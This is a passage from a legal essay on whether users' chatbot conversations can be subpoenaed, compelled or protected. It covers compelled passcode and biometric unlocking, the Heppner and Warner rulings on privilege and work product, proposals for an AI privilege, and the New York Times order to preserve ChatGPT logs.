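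Now suppose that investigators have already subpoenaed Ruth's account data. They know that an account in her name, paid for with her card, was in use for most of an hour on Tuesday night and again on Thursday. Her brother has told them she said she had talked things over with ChatGPT. They ask her only for the conversations from those two days. OpenAI could confirm that her copy is genuine, as the accountants could in *Fisher*, so handing it over would add almost nothing to what the investigators know. A judge could order her to do so even if prosecutors had not read any of the conversations.

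The wording of a subpoena affects what the user reveals by complying. Login records show that she used the service but not what she discussed, so if the subpoena asked for "the conversation about your insurance claim", complying would reveal that there had been one.

A paper diary is harder to demand in this way. The existence of Senator Packwood's diary was a foregone conclusion only because he had mentioned it to investigators, whereas OpenAI's records show when Ruth was writing even if she never tells anyone.

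### The password or the files

A passcode is closer to Stevens's combination than to his key, since it usually exists only in the owner's memory. Most courts accept that stating or entering one is a kind of testimony, but they disagree about the foregone-conclusion exception. Some ask whether the government already knows that the suspect has the password, others ask whether it knows about the files behind it, and two have refused to apply the exception to passwords at all.

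| Court | What the government must already know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit (2012) | That files exist on the drives and that he can open them | No order to decrypt |
| Massachusetts, *Gelfgatt* (2014) | That the computers are his and that he can decrypt them | Order to decrypt |
| Massachusetts, *Jones* (2019) | That he knows the password, beyond a reasonable doubt | Order to unlock |
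| Pennsylvania, *Davis* (2019) | No amount of knowledge is enough | No order to disclose |
| Indiana, *Seo* (2020) | That she knows the password, that the files exist and that she has them | No order to unlock |
| New Jersey, *Andrews* (2020) | That the passcode exists, that he has it and that it works | Order to disclose |
| Illinois, *Sneed* (2023) | The same as in New Jersey | Order to unlock |
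| Utah, *Valdez* (2023) | No amount of knowledge is enough for a spoken passcode | Jury should not have heard of his refusal |

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, considered the case of a man suspected of having child abuse images on encrypted hard drives. The government's examiner conceded that the drives might be empty, because the software made blank space look like encrypted files. The prosecutors therefore couldn't say whether the drives held any files, let alone which ones.

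Leon Gelfgatt, a Massachusetts lawyer accused of mortgage fraud, told police that he could decrypt his computers but wouldn't. Because of that admission, the state's highest court held that he would reveal nothing new by decrypting them. In *Jones*, police had found the phone in the defendant's pocket, and he had once given them its number as his own. The same court ruled that such evidence can prove that a suspect knows the password, but that prosecutors must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

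Joseph Davis, like Gelfgatt, talked to investigators. He told them that his password had 64 characters and added, "We both know what's on there." The Pennsylvania Supreme Court still ruled for him, 4–3. The US Supreme Court had applied the exception only to business and financial records, and the Pennsylvania court would not extend it to what a person remembers.

In Indiana, police accused Katelin Seo of harassing a man with calls and texts from disguised numbers, and a detective wanted to search her iPhone for apps she might have used. The state could not show that any particular file was on the phone. According to Criminal Legal News' *Indiana Supreme Court*, the court ruled that the Fifth Amendment protects the act of unlocking unless the state can show that it already knows what that act would reveal.

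In the New Jersey case, prosecutors accused a sheriff's officer, Robert Andrews, of tipping off a drug suspect. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2020) read *Fisher* and *Hubbell* as separating the act of production from the documents, and concluded by 4–3 that the relevant act was producing the passcodes. A warrant already covered the contents of the phones. The test is easy to meet. *NJ: Court order for cell phone passcodes is a 5A question* (2022) quotes a 2022 appeals ruling that reversed a judge who had refused to order a defendant to disclose his passcode. The appeals court ruled that the state had enough evidence about the phone.

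In 2019, an Illinois appeals court refused to order a suspect to disclose his passcode, reasoning that the state wanted the phone's contents, not the passcode itself, according to Techdirt's *Top Court In Illinois Says Compelling Password Production Isn’t A Fifth Amendment* (2023). Four years later, the state's highest court reversed this approach, considering only the passcode, and ruled against Keiron Sneed, a forgery suspect.

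In the Utah case, Alfonso Valdez refused to tell police his passcode, and at trial the prosecution invited the jury to hold his refusal against him. Utah argued, among other things, that this was a fair response because Valdez had made an issue of the phone's contents (the Federalist Society's *Utah Supreme Court Recognizes Fifth Amendment Right in Phone Passcodes*). The court rejected Utah's arguments, reasoning that telling an officer a passcode is ordinary speech and that the foregone conclusion exception was made for people who hand over documents. The judges left open what would happen if police told a suspect to unlock the phone himself without revealing the code.

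The US Supreme Court has not settled these questions. It declined to hear Andrews's appeal in 2021. EFF urged the Court to hear Sneed's appeal, arguing in a *Sneed v. Illinois* brief (2023) that entering a passcode is not an act of production. Utah argued in its *UT v. Valdez* petition (2024) that a passcode with no meaning of its own isn't testimony.

Suspects in Europe have less protection. In *Minteh v. France* (May 2026), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that a state may compel a suspect to reveal his phone's password without violating the right against self-incrimination. Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026) calls the judgment significant but its treatment of new technology "unconvincing".

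### What a person admits by unlocking a phone

Scholars mainly disagree about what a suspect implicitly states by entering a password. The law professor Orin Kerr argues in *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2018) that the only implied statement is that the suspect knows the password. Kerr would therefore let a judge order the suspect to enter it whenever the government can show that knowledge independently. People often know the passcode to a partner's or a child's phone without knowing what is on it, which supports Kerr's view. In *The Fifth Amendment limits on forced decryption* (2016), he criticised the Eleventh Circuit for getting this exception to the privilege wrong and urged the Third Circuit to correct the error.

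In 2017, the Third Circuit upheld an order requiring Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, to unlock his devices. It ruled on narrower grounds, but suggested in a footnote that the right question was probably whether he knew the password. Rawls said he had forgotten it. He spent more than four years in jail for contempt before the court ruled in 2020 that the limit was 18 months.

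Another law professor, Laurent Sacharoff, replied to Kerr in *What Am I Really Saying When I Open My Smartphone?* (2019). He compares a suspect who opens his own phone to one who answers a subpoena for documents, because both hand files over to the government and thereby admit to possessing them. He would require the government to show that it already knows, with reasonable particularity, which files the suspect has.

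Kerr describes the act of entering a passcode more accurately than Sacharoff does. Hubbell had to search his papers and choose among them, while a person who types six digits makes no such choice. But under Kerr's rule the protection almost disappears for phones, because nearly everyone knows the code to their own phone and the police can usually prove it. Sacharoff's rule keeps more of the protection, but it treats the suspect as having said something about files he may have forgotten or never seen.

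Courts in Pennsylvania and Utah have a simpler objection to both approaches. Prosecutors can't force a defendant to testify to a fact, even if they can already prove it. If telling an officer a password is testimony, it is hard to see why it should matter that prosecutors already know the defendant has it.

### Thumbs and faces

*Opening Pandora's Phone* (Ormsbee, 2025) cites an estimate that half of Americans unlock their devices with their face. They may have given up some legal protection by doing so. The Supreme Court has long allowed police to take a suspect's blood, fingerprints and handwriting, or make him stand in a lineup, because none of this requires him to disclose what he knows.

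California Highway Patrol officers stopped Jeremy Payne, who was on parole, and asked for his phone's passcode. He refused. Payne said an officer then grabbed his thumb and pressed it to the phone while he sat handcuffed in a patrol car, and the government accepted that account for the appeal. On the phone, officers found a video of cash and bags of suspected fentanyl, and a map pin that led them to a house.

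The Ninth Circuit held in *USA v. Payne* (2024) that Payne did not testify when an officer used his thumb to unlock his phone. The officer could have done the same thing if Payne had been unconscious. Payne relied on an earlier ruling that a thumbprint does the same job as a passcode and deserves the same protection. The judges answered that Fifth Amendment protection depends on whether the suspect must use his mind, and that two methods of opening the same phone can differ in that respect.

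Nine months later the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *United States of America v. Jeffrey Scott Brown* (2025), a case about the attack on the Capitol. When FBI agents arrested one of the defendants, Peter Schwartz, he offered three passwords, none of which worked. An agent then got him to open the phone with his thumb, and the prosecution later conceded that the agent had compelled him. The phone contained a message from Schwartz that read, "I threw the first chair at the cops after they maced us."

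The judges compared the unlocking to a lie-detector test, in which a racing pulse discloses a thought. By obeying, Schwartz had told the agent that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it, including which finger worked. The trial judge should therefore have excluded that information, the messages and everything the FBI obtained by using them. President Trump later pardoned Schwartz and his co-defendants, as the police-training company Lexipol notes.

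Each court said that its ruling left room for the other. The Ninth Circuit thought the result might have been different if Payne had been made to choose the finger himself, and the D.C. Circuit pointed out that Schwartz had been ordered to open the phone. Read together, the cases give a suspect more protection when an officer tells him to use his thumb than when the officer seizes it. That is a strange result for a rule against compulsion, but it follows from a test that depends on what the suspect discloses and not on how roughly the police treat him. On the same logic, holding a phone up to its owner's face is probably like seizing Payne's thumb, while ordering the owner to open it by looking at the screen is closer to what happened to Schwartz.

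Other courts have mostly agreed with the Ninth Circuit. In 2018, Minnesota's highest court allowed police to compel a fingerprint, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Lexipol advises officers to ask a prosecutor before they make anyone open a phone.

### Ruth's locked phone

If police have a warrant for Ruth's phone but don't know the code, whether she must enter it depends on where she lives. In New Jersey or Illinois, a judge could order her to do so once the state had shown, with a phone bill and a witness, that the phone was hers. In Pennsylvania, she could refuse.

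Indiana's test may be easier to meet for chats than for most files, even though it looks strict. The detective in Seo's case could not name anything on her phone, but Ruth's investigators could use OpenAI's account data to identify the nights she had been writing, and then argue that they already know the conversations exist.

Any right to refuse covers only her own help in unlocking the phone. In *Fisher*, White quoted an older line: "A party is privileged from producing evidence but not from its production." If police guess the code, break into the phone with forensic software or find it unlocked, she has no Fifth Amendment objection to their reading the chats, though the Fourth Amendment may still require a warrant.

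OpenAI's copy also weakens the remedy that Schwartz won. Evidence stays in the case if prosecutors show they would have found it lawfully without the violation. Schwartz's prosecutors had a second warrant, but their application for it relied on his thumbprint and the messages it had exposed. They also couldn't prove they had another lawful way into the phone. If agents forced Ruth to open her phone, prosecutors could still seek the same conversation from OpenAI, as long as they justified the warrant with what they had known beforehand, such as the insurer's report. The judge might then admit OpenAI's copy even if the one on her phone was excluded.

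Refusing to unlock a phone is also different from erasing it. In January 2025 customs officers at Atlanta's airport asked Samuel Tunick, an activist, for his passcode. Prosecutors say he gave the officers one that wiped the phone, and have charged him with destroying evidence. His lawyers say that officers denied him a lawyer and searched the phone illegally (The Straits Times' *US man facing charges after allegedly providing a passcode* (2026)). The phone ran GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that lets its owner set a "duress PIN" that wipes the phone. In *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN* (2026), Remillard questions whether the technology and the statute support the charge. Wiping Ruth's phone would not delete the log on OpenAI's servers.

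### An account only she can open

Suppose police do get into the phone, but Ruth has logged out of ChatGPT and nobody else knows her password. OpenAI can still answer a warrant without it, because the password controls who can log in from outside the company.

The password matters if the provider is in a country that ignores American warrants, or if the police don't know whose account it is. In the Maine case, agents had two prompts and a username but no name. If they had found a suspect and ordered him to log in to the account used to ask about Sherlock Holmes, he would have told them by succeeding that he was the man they were looking for. That would be testimony on both Kerr's and Sacharoff's views, and it would not be a foregone conclusion, because it was what the agents were trying to find out. They could order him to log in only after linking him to the account in some other way, and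 they would then have little need for the order.

If Ruth relies on the Fifth Amendment to refuse her insurer's demand for the chats, her refusal can be used against her in a way it could not be in a criminal trial. Valdez's jury should never have heard that he refused, but the Supreme Court has allowed a civil court to draw an unfavourable conclusion from a party's silence. Ruth could therefore lose her claim by withholding the chats.

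### A service to which she holds the only key

The Fifth Amendment matters most when the provider stores chats it cannot read. Suppose Ruth's conversations are encrypted with a key derived from a passphrase that only she knows. A warrant to the provider would yield scrambled text and perhaps a list of dates and file sizes, so investigators who wanted to read the conversations would have to go to her.

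The outcome would then depend on which court heard the case. In New Jersey, the state would have to prove that she knew the passphrase, and regular use of the account from her phone would be strong evidence that she did. The Eleventh Circuit would ask what prosecutors already knew about the files. The provider's list would give them more than they had in the court's 2012 case, where the drives might have been empty, but it would not show that any conversation concerned a laptop. Under *Hubbell*, they could not fill that gap by arguing that people generally tell chatbots about their problems.

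Ruth could lose that protection depending on the details of the design. If the key is stored on her phone and her thumbprint releases it, an officer in California can press her thumb to the sensor without asking her anything. And if she had sent her brother a screenshot of the Tuesday conversation, he could give it to the police, who would not need the key or her help to read it.

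## Notes made with a chatbot before trial: Heppner and Warner

Encryption protects Ruth's log only while nobody else can read it, but a privilege can still help after the other side has read it, because a judge can forbid its use. Two protections matter to people who use a chatbot to prepare for a court case. The attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, though an opponent who shows a substantial need can sometimes overcome it.

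On 10 February 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude were not protected, while a federal judge in Michigan ruled that Sohyon Warner did not have to give her ChatGPT material to the company she was suing.

### Thirty-one documents from Heppner's home

Prosecutors accused Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. Judge Jed Rakoff recounts in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that Heppner had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target when he used Claude to write reports on the defences he might raise. He had lawyers, but they had not suggested he do this. FBI agents with a warrant then searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges, so they did not need to request the records from Anthropic.

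Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege. They said he had typed things they had told him into Claude, had written the reports in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. The prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside until the judge ruled.

Rakoff thought the attorney-client claim failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer, since a discussion of the law between two non-lawyers is not privileged. Some commentators had compared Claude to a word processor that runs on a company's servers, but he replied that using a word processor doesn't create a privilege. He added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline. He took the phrase from Ira Robbins, a law professor who opposes a privilege for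 AI.

Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and could disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities", even without a subpoena. He added that another judge in his court, in the New York Times litigation, had found that users have only weak privacy interests in chats they give to OpenAI.

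Rakoff's remaining ground for denying privilege was that Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice. He called this a closer question, because Heppner said he was preparing to talk to his lawyers. But Heppner had acted on his own, so Rakoff asked only whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it answered that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended finding one. Heppner later sent the reports to his lawyers, but an unprivileged document doesn't become privileged when a lawyer receives it.

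Handwritten notes would probably have had a stronger claim to privilege. Rakoff accepted that a client's confidential notes for a lawyer can be privileged, but said that Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. He added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in anything privileged that his lawyers had told him, he had given up the privilege in that too.

Rakoff rejected the work-product claim for a reason that had little to do with AI. He read the appeals court's decisions as protecting lawyers' thinking, so the material had to be prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request, or at least disclose the lawyer's strategy. Heppner's reports had affected his lawyers' strategy but did not reflect it. Rakoff declined to follow a 2021 decision from his own court that had protected material a client prepared without a lawyer's direction.

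### How much depended on the privacy policy

Lawyers who advise companies have focused on the privacy policy, because a company can change its contract more easily than its clients' habits. In *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026), the law firm Debevoise notes that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude, and suggests that a court might treat an enterprise version differently, since the provider doesn't train on the text and promises to keep it private. The firm also thinks the opinion leaves a possible claim, though a hard one to prove, for a user who never read the policy and could show that no human was likely to see her chats.

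Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that the reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. That is the better reading, because a stricter contract answers the objection about confidentiality but doesn't make the model a lawyer, so an employee who consults it on her own initiative still isn't asking a lawyer for advice.

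The confidentiality ground has also weakened since February. Four months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court did not accept that users lose Fourth Amendment protection because a provider's terms warn them about disclosure. Privilege is a separate question, since a client must keep a conversation from outsiders in general, not only from the police. But Rakoff drew on a ruling about users' privacy interests to decide it, and a judge writing today would have to address *Chatrie*.

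Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have played a part similar to the accountant's in *United States v. Kovel*. In that 1961 case, the Second Circuit held that a client's talk with an accountant can be privileged if the accountant is helping the lawyer give legal advice. According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*, *Kovel* requires that such a helper be engaged to assist with legal advice, be supervised by the lawyer, and owe a duty of confidentiality. A consumer chatbot would have trouble meeting the last condition. Debevoise advises clients to state in the prompt that they are working at a lawyer's direction, which helps only if it is true.

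### "My thought process"

Warner was suing Gilbarco and its parent company, and was representing herself by the time they requested every document concerning her use of AI in connection with the lawsuit. She answered that she had used ChatGPT to help draft text and that the defendants "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request because it came after the deadline and the material had little or no relevance. He added that even if the material were relevant, it was protected as work product. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protect documents prepared for litigation by a party as well as by a lawyer, so a person without a lawyer can use that protection. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* calls the rule's text "about as clear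 as a rule can be". Because Patti could have refused the request for lateness alone, his discussion of AI carries less weight.

The defendants argued that Warner had waived work-product protection by typing her material into ChatGPT. Telling almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but a party loses work-product protection only by showing the material to an adversary or making it likely that an adversary will get it. Patti found that Warner had done neither, and added that chatbots are "tools, not persons", even if people administer them in the background.

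Above the Law's *The Heppner and Warner Rulings* (2026) criticises the Warner judge for ignoring Rakoff's concern that the provider kept the text and trained on it. The criticism would be serious if Warner had claimed attorney-client privilege. To defeat work-product protection, Gilbarco would have to show that OpenAI's storage or training made the company likely to see her drafts. Training on millions of conversations hardly makes that likely, and if Gilbarco subpoenaed OpenAI, the dispute would return to the same judge.

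In the same order, Patti declined to make the company give Warner two reports on its internal investigations, because they too had been made for litigation. He wrote that each side was trying to obtain the other's thought processes, and he denied both requests.

### Lawyers, executives and people without lawyers

Courts had already considered prompts typed by lawyers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their books. Before suing, their lawyers asked ChatGPT about the books and attached some of the answers to the complaint. OpenAI wanted the rest, including tests whose results did not help the authors. In August 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled that the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question the model and therefore deserved the strongest form of work-product protection. The authors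 had to produce only the material behind the examples in their complaint. The prompts stayed protected even though the lawyers had typed them into their opponent's product, which looks like disclosure to an adversary under Patti's test.

Later rulings have mostly followed *Warner*. In Colorado, Archie Morgan was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer. The company wanted the name of his AI tool, to check whether he had given it confidential documents. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that his AI material could be work product. She noted that courts had given the same protection to diaries and notebooks that a party wrote for a lawsuit. A litigant's diary can therefore have more protection than Senator Packwood's had, but only if it was written for a lawsuit.

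She argued that chatbot users have a stronger claim to privacy than email users, because companies design chatbots to "simulate empathy, foster trust" and draw out personal information. Rakoff had treated the lack of a human relationship as a reason to refuse protection, but she thought the imitation of one helped explain why a user might reasonably expect privacy. Morgan still had to name the tool, because he had not shown how its name would disclose his strategy. She also barred both sides from putting confidential documents into any AI service whose contract lets the provider train on them, though she acknowledged that this hurts people who can't afford enterprise software.

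The Texas Business Court went further than the self-represented cases in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Kris Tate, a principal of the plaintiff company, had used ChatGPT to prepare for the case. Companies generally can't appear in court without a lawyer, so his position was closer to Heppner's than to Warner's. Kelly, Pencook and colleagues (2026) report in *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* that Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and protected all but a few pages. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and Dorfman rejected Rakoff's approach to waiver.

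Despite this protection, the plaintiff had to disclose which case materials it had shared with ChatGPT, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Kelly and colleagues note that an opponent can use such a disclosure to allege that the plaintiff broke a confidentiality order.

These requests all went to the user, but in New York, the opponents of John Recchio, who was representing himself in a business dispute, subpoenaed OpenAI for his prompts, uploads and the replies. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena in *Assini v Hayward* (2026) because she found the Colorado reasoning persuasive. New York's rule protects material only if a party prepared it solely for litigation, and she did not check which chats met that test. That makes the decision generous to Recchio and vulnerable on appeal, and his opponents told The Law Reporters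 that they intended to appeal.

| Case | Kind of case | Who typed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay* (2024) | Federal civil | Lawyers | Protected, apart from prompts behind the complaint |
| *Warner* (2026) | Federal civil | Party without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Heppner* (2026) | Federal criminal | Defendant with lawyers, acting alone | Not protected |
| *Morgan* (2026) | Federal civil | Party without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
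| *Tate Group* (2026) | Texas civil | Principal of a company | Mostly protected, but the company had to list what it uploaded |
| *Assini* (2026) | New York civil | Party without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

No appeals court had ruled on the question when Kelly and colleagues wrote in June 2026. In July, New England Biz Law Update (2026) observed that the courts that had considered it for people without lawyers had reached the same conclusions.

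A later ruling concerns experts, who must disclose the basis of the opinions they give in court. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge ruled that this basis included the prompts an expert's team had used to choose which documents she read. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. Prompts can therefore be evidence when an expert's assistant types them, even though a litigant's own prompts can be private preparation.

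### Why Heppner lost and Warner won

The two rulings differ partly because civil and criminal procedure differ. The federal civil rule expressly protects a party's own preparation. The criminal rules similarly say that a defendant need not hand over documents he made during the investigation or defence of the case. Heppner relied on this, but Rakoff answered that the prosecutors had not asked him for the documents, because agents had already seized them. Rakoff was right on the wording of the rule. The result is still odd, because the government could not have demanded the documents from Heppner before trial but could read them once its agents had taken them from his house.

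Roth and Wexler, in the law review essay *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026), answer that these rules show that work product belongs to parties as well as lawyers, and that Rakoff was wrong to assume otherwise. They concede that a warrant can reach privileged papers and that the prosecutors might have shown a substantial need for these, but object that the argument never reached these questions. They acknowledge that some courts agree with Rakoff. In 2017 a federal judge in Alabama refused work-product protection to notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about what to discuss with his lawyers. In such a court, notes a client writes on a notepad would get no more work-product protection than notes made with a chatbot.

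Whether a chatbot is a person or a tool matters less than the amount of public argument about it suggests. Warner would have won even if ChatGPT counted as a person, because showing work product to a friendly person doesn't waive the protection.

Whether a chatbot counts as an interlocutor matters more for attorney-client privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff against Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of an AI company that serves courts, who had argued that it doesn't. Rakoff can be accused of inconsistency because he treated Claude as too little like a person to be a confidant but enough like one to be a third party who hears a secret. That charge can be answered by treating Anthropic, which stores the text and may use it, as the third party. His critics can then object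 that Google stores the drafts people write to their lawyers in Google Docs, and courts do not usually ask whether that defeats the privilege. A chatbot company that trains on the text does more with it than a storage company, but that difference depends on the contract and would disappear for a user who had switched training off.

### Roth and Wexler's test

Roth and Wexler would protect some of these conversations without deciding what a chatbot is. Courts already extend the attorney-client privilege to outsiders whose help a client needs in order to consult a lawyer, such as an interpreter. The *Kovel* court described the helper as "necessary, or at least highly useful", and saw no important difference between an interpreter the lawyer finds and one the client brings along. Roth and Wexler therefore think Rakoff gave too much weight to whether Heppner's lawyers had directed him.

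Under this test, a client who uses a chatbot to put events in order before a meeting, or to turn an idea into words the lawyer will understand, could claim the privilege. She would have to prove that she needed the help, perhaps with a statement from her lawyer. Roth and Wexler are thinking especially of people whose public defenders have too many cases to give them much time. They would not protect every request for a second opinion, and they admit that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

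The hard question is whether a chatbot is "necessary". Some courts require that the helper be "nearly indispensable", as an interpreter plainly is. A chatbot saves time, and a client with an overworked lawyer can nearly always say that she needed to save time. Roth and Wexler reply that the classic cases are also about time, because a lawyer with enough time could have learned accountancy or the client's language. Their argument is clever, but it would stretch the test a long way. It is strongest for clients who have trouble writing or explaining themselves, since for them a chatbot does much of what an interpreter does.

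They reject one argument often made on Heppner's behalf. Suppose a man tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and writes the same confession in his diary that night. The diary isn't privileged, though what he told the lawyer still is. The same is true of a confession typed into a chatbot, even if the user has also told a lawyer.

By that reasoning, most of Ruth's log isn't protected. On Tuesday she had no lawyer and no lawsuit in prospect, and was trying to decide what to do. If she had asked a lawyer the same question and got the same warning, the conversation would probably have been privileged, because people are supposed to be able to find out whether something is illegal. She asked ChatGPT instead, and telling a lawyer about it in March won't protect what she typed in January.

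Her later chats may be better protected. If the insurer refuses to pay and she sues without a lawyer, the chats in which she works out her arguments look much like Warner's. Protecting those chats wouldn't protect the underlying facts, so the insurer's lawyer could still ask her under oath when the laptop died. If prosecutors in Manhattan charge her instead, and she has been using a chatbot on her own initiative to plan a defence, she is in the same position as Heppner, whose chats weren't protected.

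### Altman's proposal and the privilege for therapists

Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" on 5 June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve chats. He wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Ifrah Law's *AI Conversations Feel Private* explains the reasoning, which is that people tell chatbots what they would tell a lawyer, doctor or spouse, expect it to stay private, and may experience the exchange as a relationship. The firm thinks federal courts are unlikely to adopt such a broad privilege soon.

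Federal judges have the power to develop privileges case by case, in the light of "reason and experience", as the Supreme Court did in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot a man dead and afterwards had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The man's family sued Redmond and wanted the notes. She and the social worker refused to hand them over, the judge told the jurors they could assume the notes were unfavourable, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

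The Supreme Court ruled for Redmond and recognised a privilege for confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist in the course of diagnosis or treatment. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that therapy works only if patients speak freely, and that citizens' mental health is a public good. He thought the courts would lose little evidence, because patients who feared disclosure would not make damaging statements to their therapists. He refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence in each case, since patients can't rely on a promise of confidentiality that a judge might later override. He also extended the privilege to social workers, partly because poorer people often turn to them for counselling.

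That last point is the strongest support in *Jaffee* for Altman's proposal. Someone who can't afford a therapist may talk to a chatbot for the same reasons that another person sees a therapist, but the law protects only the person who could pay. Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent can also be used to support the proposal. He thought most people would miss advice from their mothers more than a psychotherapist's, yet "there is no mother-child privilege". H2O's *Excerpt from Jaffee v. Redmond*, in an online casebook, introduces the dissent to students as a challenge to the assumptions behind all privileges. But Scalia concluded that the Court should not have created a new privilege, and his example is awkward for Altman because a person who confides in her mother has a trusting human relationship and still gets no privilege.

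Stevens's claim that little evidence would be lost is hard to apply to chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already type things into them without any privilege, so a new one would remove evidence that now exists. Defenders of a privilege can answer that many users don't know who might read their chats and will stop confiding as they find out. They may be right, in which case the argument for a privilege will get stronger as more prosecutions make the news, but for now it rests on a prediction.

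The privilege for therapists is also narrower than it sounds. *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a case note in a psychiatric law journal, describes a Ninth Circuit decision that a person's earlier treatment by a therapist doesn't make a later meeting with that therapist confidential. The court looked at why the person spoke, when and where the two met, and whether anyone asked for or provided mental health care. Few chats would clearly pass such a test. Ruth, for example, opened ChatGPT to ask about a claim form and ended up talking about her family. In the Michigan case, Patti protected Warner's ChatGPT material but ordered her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor.

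### Robbins and the replies to him

Robbins (2025), in *Against an AI Privilege*, accepts that many people use chatbots somewhat like therapists, especially when shame or cost keeps them from a professional. He considers whether a privilege would encourage them to be candid and protect their autonomy, but rejects it. The established privileges rest on professional duties, confidentiality safeguards and ways to hold the confidant accountable, and a chatbot company offers none of these in the same form. A privilege would also deprive courts of evidence and help companies shield their systems from scrutiny.

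The argument about duties is right about current law, but a legislature could impose duties of confidentiality on providers and make the privilege depend on them. Robbins limits his claim to present conditions, so he could accept such a change. Even then, chatbot users would have only a company's promise about its computers, and regulation couldn't give them an identifiable person whom they have chosen and can hold to account, as clients have in a lawyer or therapist.

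Protecting chatbot conversations could keep evidence out of court. Roth and Wexler, who want more protection than Robbins does, say that prompts in which a suspect in killings in Florida asked how best to conceal the crime should undoubtedly remain available. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* adds that people might pass ordinary documents through a chatbot just to hide them, which it calls "privilege laundering". Courts already hold that sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, and they could apply the same rule to chatbots. They would have more trouble separating protected conversations from the rest, because a single account may hold recipes, legal questions and a confession. Robbins warns that judges can't work out the purpose of conversations on that scale.

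His point about companies is the most persuasive. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuit, the families need the killer's ChatGPT logs to show what the product wrote to her. Attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. If an AI privilege did too, OpenAI might have been able to cite a dead user's privacy against the families of the people she killed. A statute could avoid this by giving the privilege to the user alone and making an exception for claims that the chatbot caused harm, as the law already does for some disputes between lawyers and clients. Altman did not address these details in his short post, and his company has an interest in how they are settled.

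Roth and Wexler want judges to apply the existing rules properly first, and to say so openly if they then expand or narrow them. They don't defend a separate AI privilege. Their approach would help a defendant preparing for trial, but it wouldn't protect Ruth's Tuesday conversation, which had no connection with a lawyer or a lawsuit. To protect her conversation, a court or legislature would have to decide that private reflection deserves protection even when nobody on the other side of the conversation owes the writer a duty.

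## The order to keep ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The publishers suing OpenAI in Manhattan wanted millions of chats as evidence of what ChatGPT writes, whereas *Heppner* and *Warner* each concerned a particular person's chats. None of the users whose chats the publishers wanted was a party to the case. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted, and in November she ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations from its archive.

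### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023. It alleged that OpenAI had copied millions of Times articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. The second claim depends on what ChatGPT wrote, and the logs are the best record of that.

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a decision from the same court, the judge wrote that a party who reasonably anticipates litigation must suspend routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" on relevant documents to preserve them. Lawyers call the loss or destruction of such evidence spoliation. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order a remedy if a party lost electronic data by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it. The harshest remedies, such as telling jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable, require proof that the party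 meant to keep the data from its opponent.

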